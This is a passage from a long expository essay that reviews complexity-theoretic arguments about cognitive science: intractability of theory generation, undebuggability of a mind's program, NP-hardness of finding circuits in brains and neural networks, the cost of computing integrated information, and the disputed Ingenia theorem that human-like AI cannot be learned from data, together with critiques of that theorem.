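Rich and colleagues conclude from their theorems that scientists should not try to replace their thinking with an algorithm or a very strict set of rules. A fixed procedure may search only a small part of the possible explanations while its users believe it is searching all of them. Users may also be tempted to assume that the mind is simpler than they really think it is, because otherwise the procedure would take too long.

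They recommend that the field allow as many different approaches as possible, since no fixed number of efficient procedures running in parallel can solve an intractable problem. Every real community of scientists is finite, so variety does not remove the exponential growth, but it does make everyone less likely to search the same small part of the space of possibilities.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest conclude that cognitive science cannot be automated, partly because generating theories is provably intractable. They cite the 2021 theorems and a 2024 theorem about learning human behaviour from data. They also say that any efficient procedure for generating theories of human-level capacities can produce only "decoys", which look like theories of the mind but are not. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van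 Rooij tells psychologists that "you simply can't automate science".

The 2021 theorems do not support so strong a conclusion. They rule out an efficient procedure that finds a short consistent explanation for every data set in a hard language. Human scientists have no such procedure either. Rich and colleagues assume that scientists' powers of inference are tractable, and van Rooij and Guest accept that computational limits apply to scientists as well. On that assumption, scientists theorise by an efficient process, so if every efficient process produced only decoys, human theories would be decoys too. A limit that applies equally to people and machines can't show that only people can do cognitive science. Showing that would require identifying something in human theorising that a program could not do.

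Van Rooij and Guest write that, without a reliable procedure, scientists can only propose theories, which will often be badly wrong, and analyse rigorously what each can and cannot explain. But a program can also propose and test theories. Theorem 4 even implies that checking a theory against the data is easy to automate. Mathematicians search for proofs in the same way, and AI systems have succeeded at this even though finding short proofs is hard in general.

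Several groups are already automating the search for theories. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cycle in which AI systems design experiments, simulate the participants, write models of the results and judge which findings are interesting enough to test on people. In one existing system, GeCCo, a language model writes theories as short computer programs and revises them according to how well they predict behaviour. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes another, in which a reasoning model repeatedly revises the code of a cognitive model. The predictions of Centaur, a large model trained on data from many psychology experiments, guide these revisions.

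Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny change to a program can break it, so the search cannot simply proceed by small improvements. Different mechanisms may also produce identical behaviour, in which case recordings of brain activity might help to choose between them. The search is not guaranteed to find the best theory, and it cannot discover a theory that its language cannot express, a limit close to the warning about small corners. They therefore leave people to choose the questions, design the languages for theories and experiments, and collect the human data. This partial automation does not require the universal procedure that the theorems exclude.

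A more serious objection to these systems is that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that earlier systems produced models that predict well but says that this is not enough. A generated model may, for example, predict a person's choice by using outcomes that the person had not yet seen. The paper's own system tries to prevent this by adding structural requirements to the search.

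Van Rooij and Guest make the same distinction, but it doesn't follow from the 2021 theorems. In the formal task, any sufficiently short description that fits the data counts as an explanation, so scientists have to judge by other means whether it explains anything.

Their remaining reasons for caution do not depend on complexity theory. Guest warns in the Radboud statement that relying on AI may keep researchers stuck in existing theories and leave future scientists without the skill to build new ones. Both risks are plausible and give reason to limit automation, and research on how scientists work could measure them.

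### Whether the theorems count against mechanism

*Intractability in Cognitive Science*, a November 2025 essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy, concludes that the same theorems are a major impediment to computational models of the mind and to the view that the mind is a machine. It argues that if inferring cognitive processes from behaviour is intractable even with perfect information, better methods and faster computers cannot remove the barrier.

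The theorems assume that the system under study is computational. The data come from an unknown function or algorithm, and Theorems 3 and 7 hold even when every function or algorithm that the language can describe is tractable. The theorems therefore show how hard it can be to identify a mechanism that certainly exists. A combination lock with ten dials has 10^10 settings, and someone who can only try them may need centuries to open it, but the lock is still a mechanism. The result for systems with few states makes this even clearer, because those systems are among the simplest machines.

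Giving up mechanism would not make the search easier either, because a functional explanation specifies what a system does and leaves open what it is made of. A philosopher who believed in an immaterial soul and wanted a short, exact account of how it responds to situations would face the same task in the same languages.

The essay also makes a more modest claim, that the theorems are a reason for humility about how much cognitive science can discover. This claim is compatible with mechanism, since the mind could be a machine whose workings people never identify. But the theorems would support even this claim only with evidence that human minds are among the hard cases, unlike most of the physical systems that scientists have described.

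## Whether a mind's full program or wiring could be understood

Dr Conjectura had only records of what a system did. A scientist who could read a mind's program, or trace every connection in a brain, could observe the mechanism directly but would still have to understand it. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Christopher Cherniak (1988) argued that nobody could understand a whole mind's program. He suggested that even if Martians gave us the correct program, we might be unable to tell that it was correct.

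### The size of the mind's program

Cherniak began by estimating how many elements the program would contain:

| Kind of element | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Memories of particular events | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Visual patterns | 200,000 |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 |
| Movements | 200,000 |
| Total | About 3 million |

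The figure for events is based on the assumption that a person learns something new every minute for 70 years, except during dreamless sleep, and forgets nine-tenths of it. Cherniak treated the total as a rough guess and allowed for up to 10 million elements.

He then checked that a brain has room for 10 million such elements. The cortex has about 5 × 10^13 synapses, the connections between neurons. If a fifth of the synapses store these elements, each element gets about a million synapses, enough for about 60 pages of text at one bit per synapse.

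If each element took 100 program statements, the mind's program would have a billion. Cherniak compared this with the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence system, which was expected to have about 10 million lines, roughly a hundredth as many. The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from an advisory panel on that system in 1985, arguing that nobody could make its software trustworthy.

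### Why nobody could check it

One way to check a program is to prove that it gives the right output for every input. Parnas reported that he had seen such proofs only for programs well under 500 lines. Cherniak added that a proof for an enormous program would itself be enormous, and that the people checking it would make mistakes.

The usual alternative is to test the program on a sample of inputs. Cherniak cites studies in which properly tested software still had about one error per 100 statements. At that rate, a program of a billion statements would have ten million errors. A tester also has to decide which inputs matter and estimate how often they arise, which for a mind depends on the whole range of human situations and purposes.

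The structure of the mind's program would make it even harder to understand. Sampling is enough to test a computer disk, because its parts work more or less independently. But a program's branches combine, so 40 yes-or-no branches in a row can produce about a trillion paths. Beliefs also affect one another, so a mistake in one can spread to many others. Cherniak notes that people partly limit this spread by keeping some beliefs separate and by not drawing every conclusion their beliefs imply.

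He also expected the mind to be a "kludge", an untidy collection of special-purpose rules. If the mind followed a few elegant principles, a checker might prove things about them and apply the results everywhere, but it could not take this shortcut with a kludge.

His last step relies on computational complexity. Exact reasoning takes too long, so people must use fast procedures that are sometimes wrong. The checker must then decide how many mistakes are acceptable and on which inputs, not just whether the program is correct. A faithful model of a person would also have to make the same mistakes.

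Most of Cherniak's argument rests on experience with large software. Complexity theory supports the claim that people need shortcuts, but Cherniak offers no theorem about how hard it is to check the mind's program, and counting the possible paths through the program doesn't prove one.

The objection that long proofs are unreliable is weaker than it used to be. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A computer checked the proof, so a reader has to trust a small checking program rather than thousands of pages of human reasoning. But seL4, at about 8,700 lines of code, is still about 100,000 times shorter than Cherniak's billion statements. The proof also needed an exact description of what the program should do, which nobody has for a mind.

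Cherniak thought people could understand some of the overall plan of the mind's program, and its smaller parts where these are separate enough to study alone. He did not conclude that the program can't exist or that nobody could build it. He also left open the possibility that a program with human-level intelligence might be much simpler than a human mind.

He also noticed that the instructions for growing a brain must be far shorter than the program of an adult mind. He estimated that the human genome has room for only 10,000 to 30,000 pages of text about the brain. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a similar comparison for artificial networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. They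 conjecture that the brain's rules for development and learning may also be far easier to understand than the results. If so, neuroscientists could explain how people come to recognise faces without being able to say how a particular adult does it.

### Experiments on a known circuit

The first formal results about wiring, in Ramaswamy's *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019), concern an ideal experiment on one animal. The experimenter knows every connection in the animal's nervous system and can record, stimulate or silence any neurons. After each intervention, the experimenter sees whether the animal still performs some behaviour, such as responding correctly to an odour.

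A set of neurons is a "degenerate circuit" for a behaviour if silencing all the other neurons leaves the behaviour intact. The whole nervous system is always one, and there may be many more. Ramaswamy lists six questions that a comprehensive understanding should let someone answer quickly, including which degenerate circuit is the smallest and which neurons belong to every degenerate circuit. He proves that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always answer even one of them.

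Ramaswamy states the result more strongly, as a need for exponentially many experiments. The proof doesn't show this. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time methods, so there could still be methods that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. The theorem also limits the total work, which includes the calculations needed to plan and interpret the experiments. Someone who knew the wiring and the behaviour of every neuron could in principle answer the questions by calculation, without any experiments. The proof shows only that the experiments and the calculations can't always both be done in polynomial time.

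Experiments face a tighter practical limit, because most animals have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. At one experiment per second, an 80-year human life allows about 2.5 billion experiments, fewer than one for every 30 neurons in the brain. Even testing neurons one at a time would take longer than a lifetime.

The theorem concerns the worst case, as Ramaswamy acknowledges, but the circuits in his proofs are not especially unusual. One proof uses a circuit made of separate modules, so modularity doesn't guarantee that a circuit is easy to understand.

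*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies circuits with feedback, in which a neuron's activity can depend on its own earlier activity. It proves that finding the smallest degenerate circuit is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. Part of the difficulty is that a circuit of n on-off neurons can pass through up to 2^n states before it settles or repeats itself. This matters less for a behaviour that takes half a second, because the neurons have time for only a limited number of steps.

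### The smallest part that produces an output

Artificial neural networks avoid the practical problems of working with animals. Researchers can read every weight, copy the network and repeat experiments. Yet *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that complete information about such networks had not produced a meaningful understanding of how they work. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved for abstract neural circuits that finding the relevant part remains hard even without these practical problems.

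Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, extended the analysis to a standard kind of artificial network, the multilayer perceptron. Its units form layers. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before, and passes the total on if it is above zero. Language models contain many networks of this kind. A year later, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, covered a much wider range of questions. One of them is:

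- Given: a multilayer perceptron M, an input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of units in M.
- Find: a circuit of at most u units from M that, on its own, gives the same output on x as M does. If there is no such circuit, answer "none".

The smallest value of u for which such a circuit exists is the size of the smallest sufficient circuit. The problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by showing that another problem, finding a group of people who are all friends with one another, can be translated into it.

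Suppose we want to know whether some four people at a party are all friends. The translation builds a network with one input unit, one unit for each person, one unit for each friendship, and one output unit. The input unit activates every person's unit. A friendship unit turns on only if both friends' units are on, and the output unit turns on only if at least six friendship units are on. If there are at least six friendships at the party, the whole network's output is on.

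If u is 12, a circuit that keeps the output on must include the input unit, the output unit and at least six friendship units, which leaves room for only four people. Four people can have six friendships only if every pair are friends. Twelve units are therefore enough exactly when the party has a group of four mutual friends. For a group of k people, the limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units. A fast method for finding small circuits could also be used to find groups of mutual friends quickly.

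The network in this proof has four layers however many people are at the party, so the problem is still intractable for shallow networks. Looking only for small circuits does not make it tractable either. Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable even if the number of layers, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit are all parameters. A network that is both shallow and narrow is easy to analyse, but only because it has few units in total.

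Adolfi and colleagues also prove that no fast method can always find a circuit close to the smallest size, under several definitions of "close".

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. With 100 on-off inputs, there are about 10^30 cases to compare. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs tested but not on others.

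### Questions with fast answers

The difficulty depends heavily on the question. The table gives some of the results for questions about particular inputs:

| Question | Complexity | With few layers and a small circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which u or fewer units are enough for the output? | NP-complete | Still hard |
| Which u or fewer units change the output if removed? | NP-complete | Still hard |
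| Which u or fewer units switch the output to that of a second input, if given their activity from that input? | NP-complete | Still hard |
| Which u or fewer units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | Still hard |
| Which set of units is enough, and what is one unit that this set can't do without? | Tractable | Tractable |
| Which units respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable | Tractable |

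Answering the last question means finding what neuroscientists call "grandmother neurons", cells that respond to one particular person or concept. A researcher can do this quickly by running the network on both groups of inputs and reading off each unit's activity. But a unit that responds to pictures of dogs doesn't necessarily affect what the network does with them.

The fifth question is how to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, an idea that Ramaswamy introduced for brains. The researcher lists the neurons in any order and imagines silencing them one by one. The behaviour is present at the start and absent once every neuron is silent, so silencing some neuron along the way must abolish it. To find such a breaking point, the researcher silences the first half of the list. If the behaviour survives, there is a breaking point in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first. Each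 experiment halves the part of the list left to search, so about 37 experiments are enough for a brain with 100 billion neurons.

The method finds a set of neurons that is enough to produce the behaviour, including one neuron the set can't do without. But the set may also contain billions of neurons that make no difference, and taking the neurons in a different order may give a different set. The method can be fast for every circuit because it guarantees so little.

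Some hard questions also become tractable when researchers narrow them. For example, a computer needs at most 2^20 tests (about a million) to find out whether an output survives the removal of any combination of units from a chosen group of 20, however large the rest of the network is.

### What researchers find in practice

Researchers have found informative circuits despite these theorems. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features that represented Texas and led to the answer Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step, and the team could get it without finding the smallest set of units that gives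 the answer. But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did.

Adolfi and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. One popular method tries removing a network's components one at a time and leaves out those that make little difference. If P ≠ NP, a method this fast can't always find the smallest circuit, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. These share some useful properties with the smallest circuit but may contain many superfluous parts.

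A critic could object that trained networks are nothing like a network built to encode friendships at a party. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but in 2025 they judged that the evidence was against it, because existing methods often gave conflicting results or found circuits that did not match the network's behaviour. This evidence is weak, because a poor method can fail even on an easy problem. Measuring how hard it is to find circuits in real networks would require exact solutions for many of them. This may be possible for a single input on small networks, since computers can translate the problem into logical formulas and solve them with existing programs.

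Engineers can also make networks easier to analyse. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they isolated small circuits whose parts they could understand. The models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the team struggled to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Neuroscientists can't rewire a human brain this way, so a limit on understanding brains need not apply equally to artificial minds.

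### Whether an explanation has to be the smallest

A more basic objection is that understanding something doesn't require finding its smallest sufficient part. A mechanic can understand a bicycle without knowing the fewest parts with which it would still roll. Ramaswamy's definition of comprehensive understanding excludes this kind of understanding, because the mechanic couldn't quickly answer every such question.

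The smallest circuit may also explain little. A list of 12 units shows which parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but not what they do or why the arrangement works. Several lists may be equally good. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that different ways of analysing the same language model can produce different circuits for the same behaviour. Redundancy in a network may make it easier to find a circuit but harder to tell which one is the explanation.

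Dropping the size limit might make the task much easier. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast method can always find a circuit of any size with no superfluous parts. They also require the circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, while researchers often accept one that reproduces most of the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying such approximate circuits next.

The hardness results matter more when someone needs a guarantee, for example that a circuit accounts for a network's behaviour on untested inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Such guarantees are compatible with the hardness results, because a method can prove something about each circuit it returns without always finding the smallest one or always finishing quickly.

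### The cost of measuring integrated information

Calculating some quantities takes a lot of computing time, even for a tiny network that researchers know completely. One such quantity is Φ (phi), the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Roughly, the theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that the whole has effects on itself that its separate parts do not have. To calculate Φ, a researcher has to compare the intact system with versions cut into parts and find the cut that makes the least difference.

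There are 511 ways to divide 10 units into two groups, and about 4 × 10^90 ways to divide the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The full calculation of integrated information also covers every subset of the units as a possible conscious system, and many possible causes and effects within each. William Mayner and colleagues, who published the standard software for it in 2018, report that its running time grows as n × 53^n for n units. Going from 10 units to 11 multiplies the work by about 58, and in practice the software can handle only about a dozen units.

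The computation needed to calculate Φ is a problem only for people who want to measure it. According to the theory, a brain has a certain Φ because of its physical structure, much as a lake has a volume, and never needs to calculate it. The Tractable Cognition thesis concerns functions that minds compute, so it gives no reason to reject the theory. But the theory is hard to test, because nobody can calculate the value it assigns to a whole brain.

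The growth rate describes one method and doesn't prove that every method must be slow. In 2018 Shohei Hidaka and Masafumi Oizumi showed that a computer can find the exact best cut in systems of hundreds of units if it uses a simpler measure of how much information a cut destroys. Anyone who uses such a measure in place of Φ has to show that the two agree closely enough, and researchers can check this directly only on very small networks.

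## The claimed proof that human-like minds cannot be learned from data

Engineers can build a network without understanding it, so a limit on explaining minds need not stop anyone from building one. The usual method is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij and colleagues announced a formal proof that nobody can create human-like or human-level cognition this way in a realistic amount of time. They wanted to counter the claim, common among AI companies, that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions.

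### The engineer's task

Dr Ingenia wants a program that behaves like a person, and can collect as many examples of human behaviour as needed. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and the data contain no errors or bias. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The theorem also assumes that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist.

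Situations and behaviours are strings of 0s and 1s. A situation s has n bits, and a behaviour has some fixed number of bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. A distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is then:

- Given: a whole number K and a way of sampling from D.
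- Find: a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. If 20 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate in each situation, this rate is 2%, and A has to beat it by the margin ε(n). The term δ(n) is the probability that the training works. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some inverse polynomial, such as 1/n or 1/n³. With situations of 1,000 bits and a margin of 1/n, a program would pass with a success rate of 2.1%.

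Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately require only a slight improvement on chance. They reason that if even this is intractable, a convincing imitation of a person must be at least as hard. They also assume that every candidate program is fast, so the difficulty lies in finding the program, not in running it.

### Telling a perfect source from a random one

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Someone promises that one of two descriptions is true:

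- Perfect: some fast program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which description is true. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this task is NP-hard even though the two cases are very far apart. With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, for example, a program's advantage over a coin toss in the Chance case is at most about one in three billion. The proof settled a question that Ker-I Ko had raised three decades earlier.

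In Hirahara's Perfect cases, the bit y follows a parity rule. The rule picks out certain positions in the string, and y is 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. For example, if the positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 gives 1 and the string 10010 gives 0. If all strings are equally likely, knowing the bit at any single position doesn't help predict y.

Such rules are nevertheless easy to learn. Each example gives an equation about which positions matter, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a rule that fits. Hirahara points out that the hard part is deciding whether such a rule can be compressed into a small program. Listing which positions matter takes one bit per position, or 1,000 bits for a string of length 1,000, while "every seventh position" takes far fewer. Since the source may not produce every possible string, many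 different rules can fit it, and a short one may be hidden among them.

### From a learning method to a contradiction

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always solved AI-by-Learning. It would then be possible to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as the only appropriate behaviour, and set K equal to k. Chance level is now 1/2.
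2. Run the learning method many times on samples from the source, and keep the program from each run.
3. Test every program on fresh samples.
4. If the best program does clearly better than 1/2, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".

In a Perfect case, a good program exists, so some of the runs should find one. If each run has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In a Chance case, no program of the permitted length has a noticeable advantage, so a program could pass only by luck. With a million tests, such luck is extremely rare, even when the difference to detect is between 50% and 51%.

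All four steps take polynomial time, so the learning method would give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem. This would contradict the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast randomized algorithm, written NP ⊄ BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The assumption implies P ≠ NP, because an ordinary algorithm is a randomized one that makes no random choices. It is unproven, but most specialists accept it.

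### The limit on the program's length

The last step works only because K limits the length of the programs. In a Chance case, a longer program might predict the source perfectly. A method allowed to return that program would pass the test, and the answer "Perfect" would be wrong.

Hirahara's remark implies that if Dr Ingenia's program may be slightly longer than n bits, it has room to list the relevant positions, and Gaussian elimination finds a perfect program in every Perfect case. The hard cases in this proof are therefore ones in which the program must be shorter than the situations it responds to.

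Language models are far outside this range. A model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers is about 300,000 times as long as a prompt of a million English words. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr Ingenia can always buy more memory, and enough memory would make the task easy for the sources in Hirahara's proof.

More memory does not make every source learnable, however. As Hirahara notes, Leslie Valiant showed in 1984 that some sources cannot be learned by any fast program if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. A good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key, however many examples they collect. The online essay *The subset parity learning problem* presents the idea as a game in which one player writes down a secret circuit and the other sees only samples of its inputs and outputs.

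The general conclusion that no fast method can learn every source therefore still holds without a tight limit on length, but it then requires stronger assumptions than NP ⊄ BPP. Nobody has proved that version of the problem NP-hard, and some results suggest that a proof would be very difficult to find.

### Decoys and "makeism"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", a system that seems human-like but isn't. They reason that engineers have limited time and so must use fast methods or stop slow ones early. Since no such method solves AI-by-Learning, the resulting systems must fail to meet even the theorem's low standard and be wrong in exponentially many situations. They say that when a system seems human-like, its users have not tested it critically enough.

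The paper extends the conclusion to models of single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because people can use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. It also argues that nobody could build a mind piece by piece. If the pieces were easy to make and easy to join, the whole would be easy to make, which would contradict the theorem.

They do not deny that cognition is computation. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that people can build cognition in a machine and that building it would explain it. Some makeists add that building it is the only way to explain it. A computational theory can be useful even if makeism is false, since theorists can prove what it implies or revise it if it turns out to be intractable. The position is consistent because cognition could be computation without people having a practical way to build it, just as a large number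 has prime factors even when nobody has a quick way to find them.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the claim more strongly in 2026. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as general as a person's. In Radboud University's statement, van Rooij says that technology companies "won't even be able to get close", even with astronomical resources.

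An NP-hardness proof gives no running time for inputs of any particular size, so the theorem can't support a comparison with the remaining life of the Sun. Van Rooij and Guest also argue that existing AI systems can't have general abilities because engineers made them in months or years. Their conclusion follows only if human behaviour is among the sources that take longer than that to learn.

### One source or every source

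Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) focuses on that missing step. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published his rebuttal in 2026. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean two things. When they describe Dr Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and the appendix requires a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution".

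In the proof, the learning method receives samples from Hirahara's artificial sources. A method that could learn only human behaviour would fail on them, so it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would not arise. Its existence would be compatible with both the theorem and NP ⊄ BPP. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every source, which, as Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known in outline since Valiant's work.

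He compares the mistake to saying that a particular logical formula is hard to solve because SAT is NP-complete. The formula may have only two literals in each clause, which would make it easy, so one has to look at the formula before calling it hard.

To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The steps of the proof stay the same because none of them uses facts about people. The argument would therefore show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it well in 2012.

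A defender might answer that ImageNet is a narrow task of fixed size, while human cognition is general and has no such limit. Guerzhoy's simpler example answers most of this objection. The task is to say whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Dr Ingenia can try all 256 thresholds and keep the one that fits the examples. This stays easy however large the images become, yet the argument would imply that it is intractable too. Generality could still make a difference, but the proof would have to account for it.

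Applying the theorem to one source raises another problem. The theorem assumes that a suitable program exists, so a method that ignores the data and prints that program would learn the source quickly. Nobody knows which program to print, but complexity theory doesn't count the work of finding a method. It can classify learning as hard only when the method has to handle a range of sources. A relevant theorem might define a range of possible human-like minds, or of possible human languages and cultures, and prove that no single fast learning method works for all of them.

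Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy accepts that better data makes Dr Ingenia's task easier. But her task is also harder than the real one because it requires success on arbitrary sources, so the result is not a lower bound.

He also reports that van Rooij emphasized on social media that the sources in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from them. He replies that this rules out very little, since a fast program can produce countless strings that no person would say or write. The 2026 restatement repeats the theorem's conclusion without answering his objection.

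### Whether human behaviour contains unlearnable parts

One way to repair the proof would be to find unlearnable sources inside human behaviour. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result. It might be impossible to learn this behaviour from a record of the messages and results alone.

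Guerzhoy doubts that such cases would establish the conclusion. People write down intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. The data may also include a program for the same algorithm. The output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key is impossible to predict, but that is because the data leave out the key. He thinks a repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable behaviour is interesting in its own right.

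People can't predict one another's secret codes either, and they are no less human for that. A program that wrote a believable coded message without knowing the key would be as human-like as a stranger who did the same. It would still fail the formal task, because the task is scored on predictions.

A few unlearnable situations also make little difference to the score. If people use secret codes in 1% of situations, a program that does no better than chance in those situations can still do far better than chance overall. Human behaviour as a whole would fail the theorem's test only if almost all of it looked random to every fast method.

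Another obstacle is that every learning method has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. A convolutional network, like the one Krizhevsky and colleagues used, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so if it learns to recognize an edge in one corner, it can recognize the same edge anywhere. This helps with photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it would be useless for Hirahara's parity rules. Guerzhoy says that a proof about human behaviour would probably have to rule out every bias that might suit that behaviour. It would also need an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

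He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human cognition. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

### How little it takes to beat chance

Requiring a program only to beat chance makes the theorem's conclusion about arbitrary sources stronger, but it also makes it easier to check whether human behaviour is one of the hard sources. Suppose there are ten possible behaviours and exactly one is appropriate in each situation, so chance level is 10%. Unless all ten are appropriate equally often, at least one is appropriate in more than 10% of situations. A program that always gives that behaviour beats chance, and Dr Ingenia can find it by counting how often each behaviour occurs in the data.

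Predicting English text is a realistic example. A random guess at the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be right once in 50,000 attempts. "The" makes up roughly one word in 20, so a program that always predicts "the", without reading the text, is about 2,500 times as accurate as chance, and its advantage doesn't shrink as the preceding text gets longer. This one-line program meets the theorem's low standard for predicting English words, although van Rooij and colleagues say that the AI systems engineers produce fail to meet that standard.

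They could fairly answer that such a program is nothing like a person, and that beating chance was meant only as a minimum requirement for a human-like system. But then the theorem gives no reason to think human behaviour is hard to learn to any higher standard. Proving that would require a theorem about a source with the regularities of human behaviour.

Trained models can do far more than predict the most common answer. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a language model, on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In 2025 they reported that, in almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. This is strong evidence that a feasible amount of training can capture a good deal of the structure in human choices, at least within such experiments.

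It is much weaker evidence that the model thinks as people do. Language models can copy a list of 200 random digits from a prompt, for instance, while most people struggle to repeat more than about seven. Van Rooij and colleagues cite several studies in which AI systems seemed human-like in easy tests but behaved quite differently from people in more careful ones. Those studies are good reasons, independent of the theorem, to doubt that current systems are accurate models of the mind.

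### Children and evolution

If the theorem did cover human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn. A child observes a limited sample of what people do and within a few years behaves like a person. Children are physical systems with limited time, so if cognition is computation, they learn by a feasible method.

Evolution has plausibly given children brains that suit the task, but this doesn't rescue the theorem's application to people, because Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one that starts in the same state as a newborn's brain. Children also get more information than a set of samples provides, because they ask questions, try things out and receive corrections, but engineers can let a program do the same.

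A suitable starting state might still be very hard to find. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy uses evolution to question this idea. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP is more reasonable than accepting such a coincidence, and that people who assume P ≠ NP in this debate may be begging the question.

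The choice is less stark than he suggests. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the one case that evolution faced. Evolution also had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and a search feasible on that scale might take a company far too long. The existence of people therefore shows that a physical process can find a suitable starting state, but not that engineers can do so within decades. Engineers do have some advantages over evolution, such as being able to study brains and to train programs on what people have written.

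### Whether performance can scale

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI performance "cannot scale up". They allow that learning may work for very simple situations, but expect the time and number of samples required to become astronomical as situations approach the complexity people deal with.

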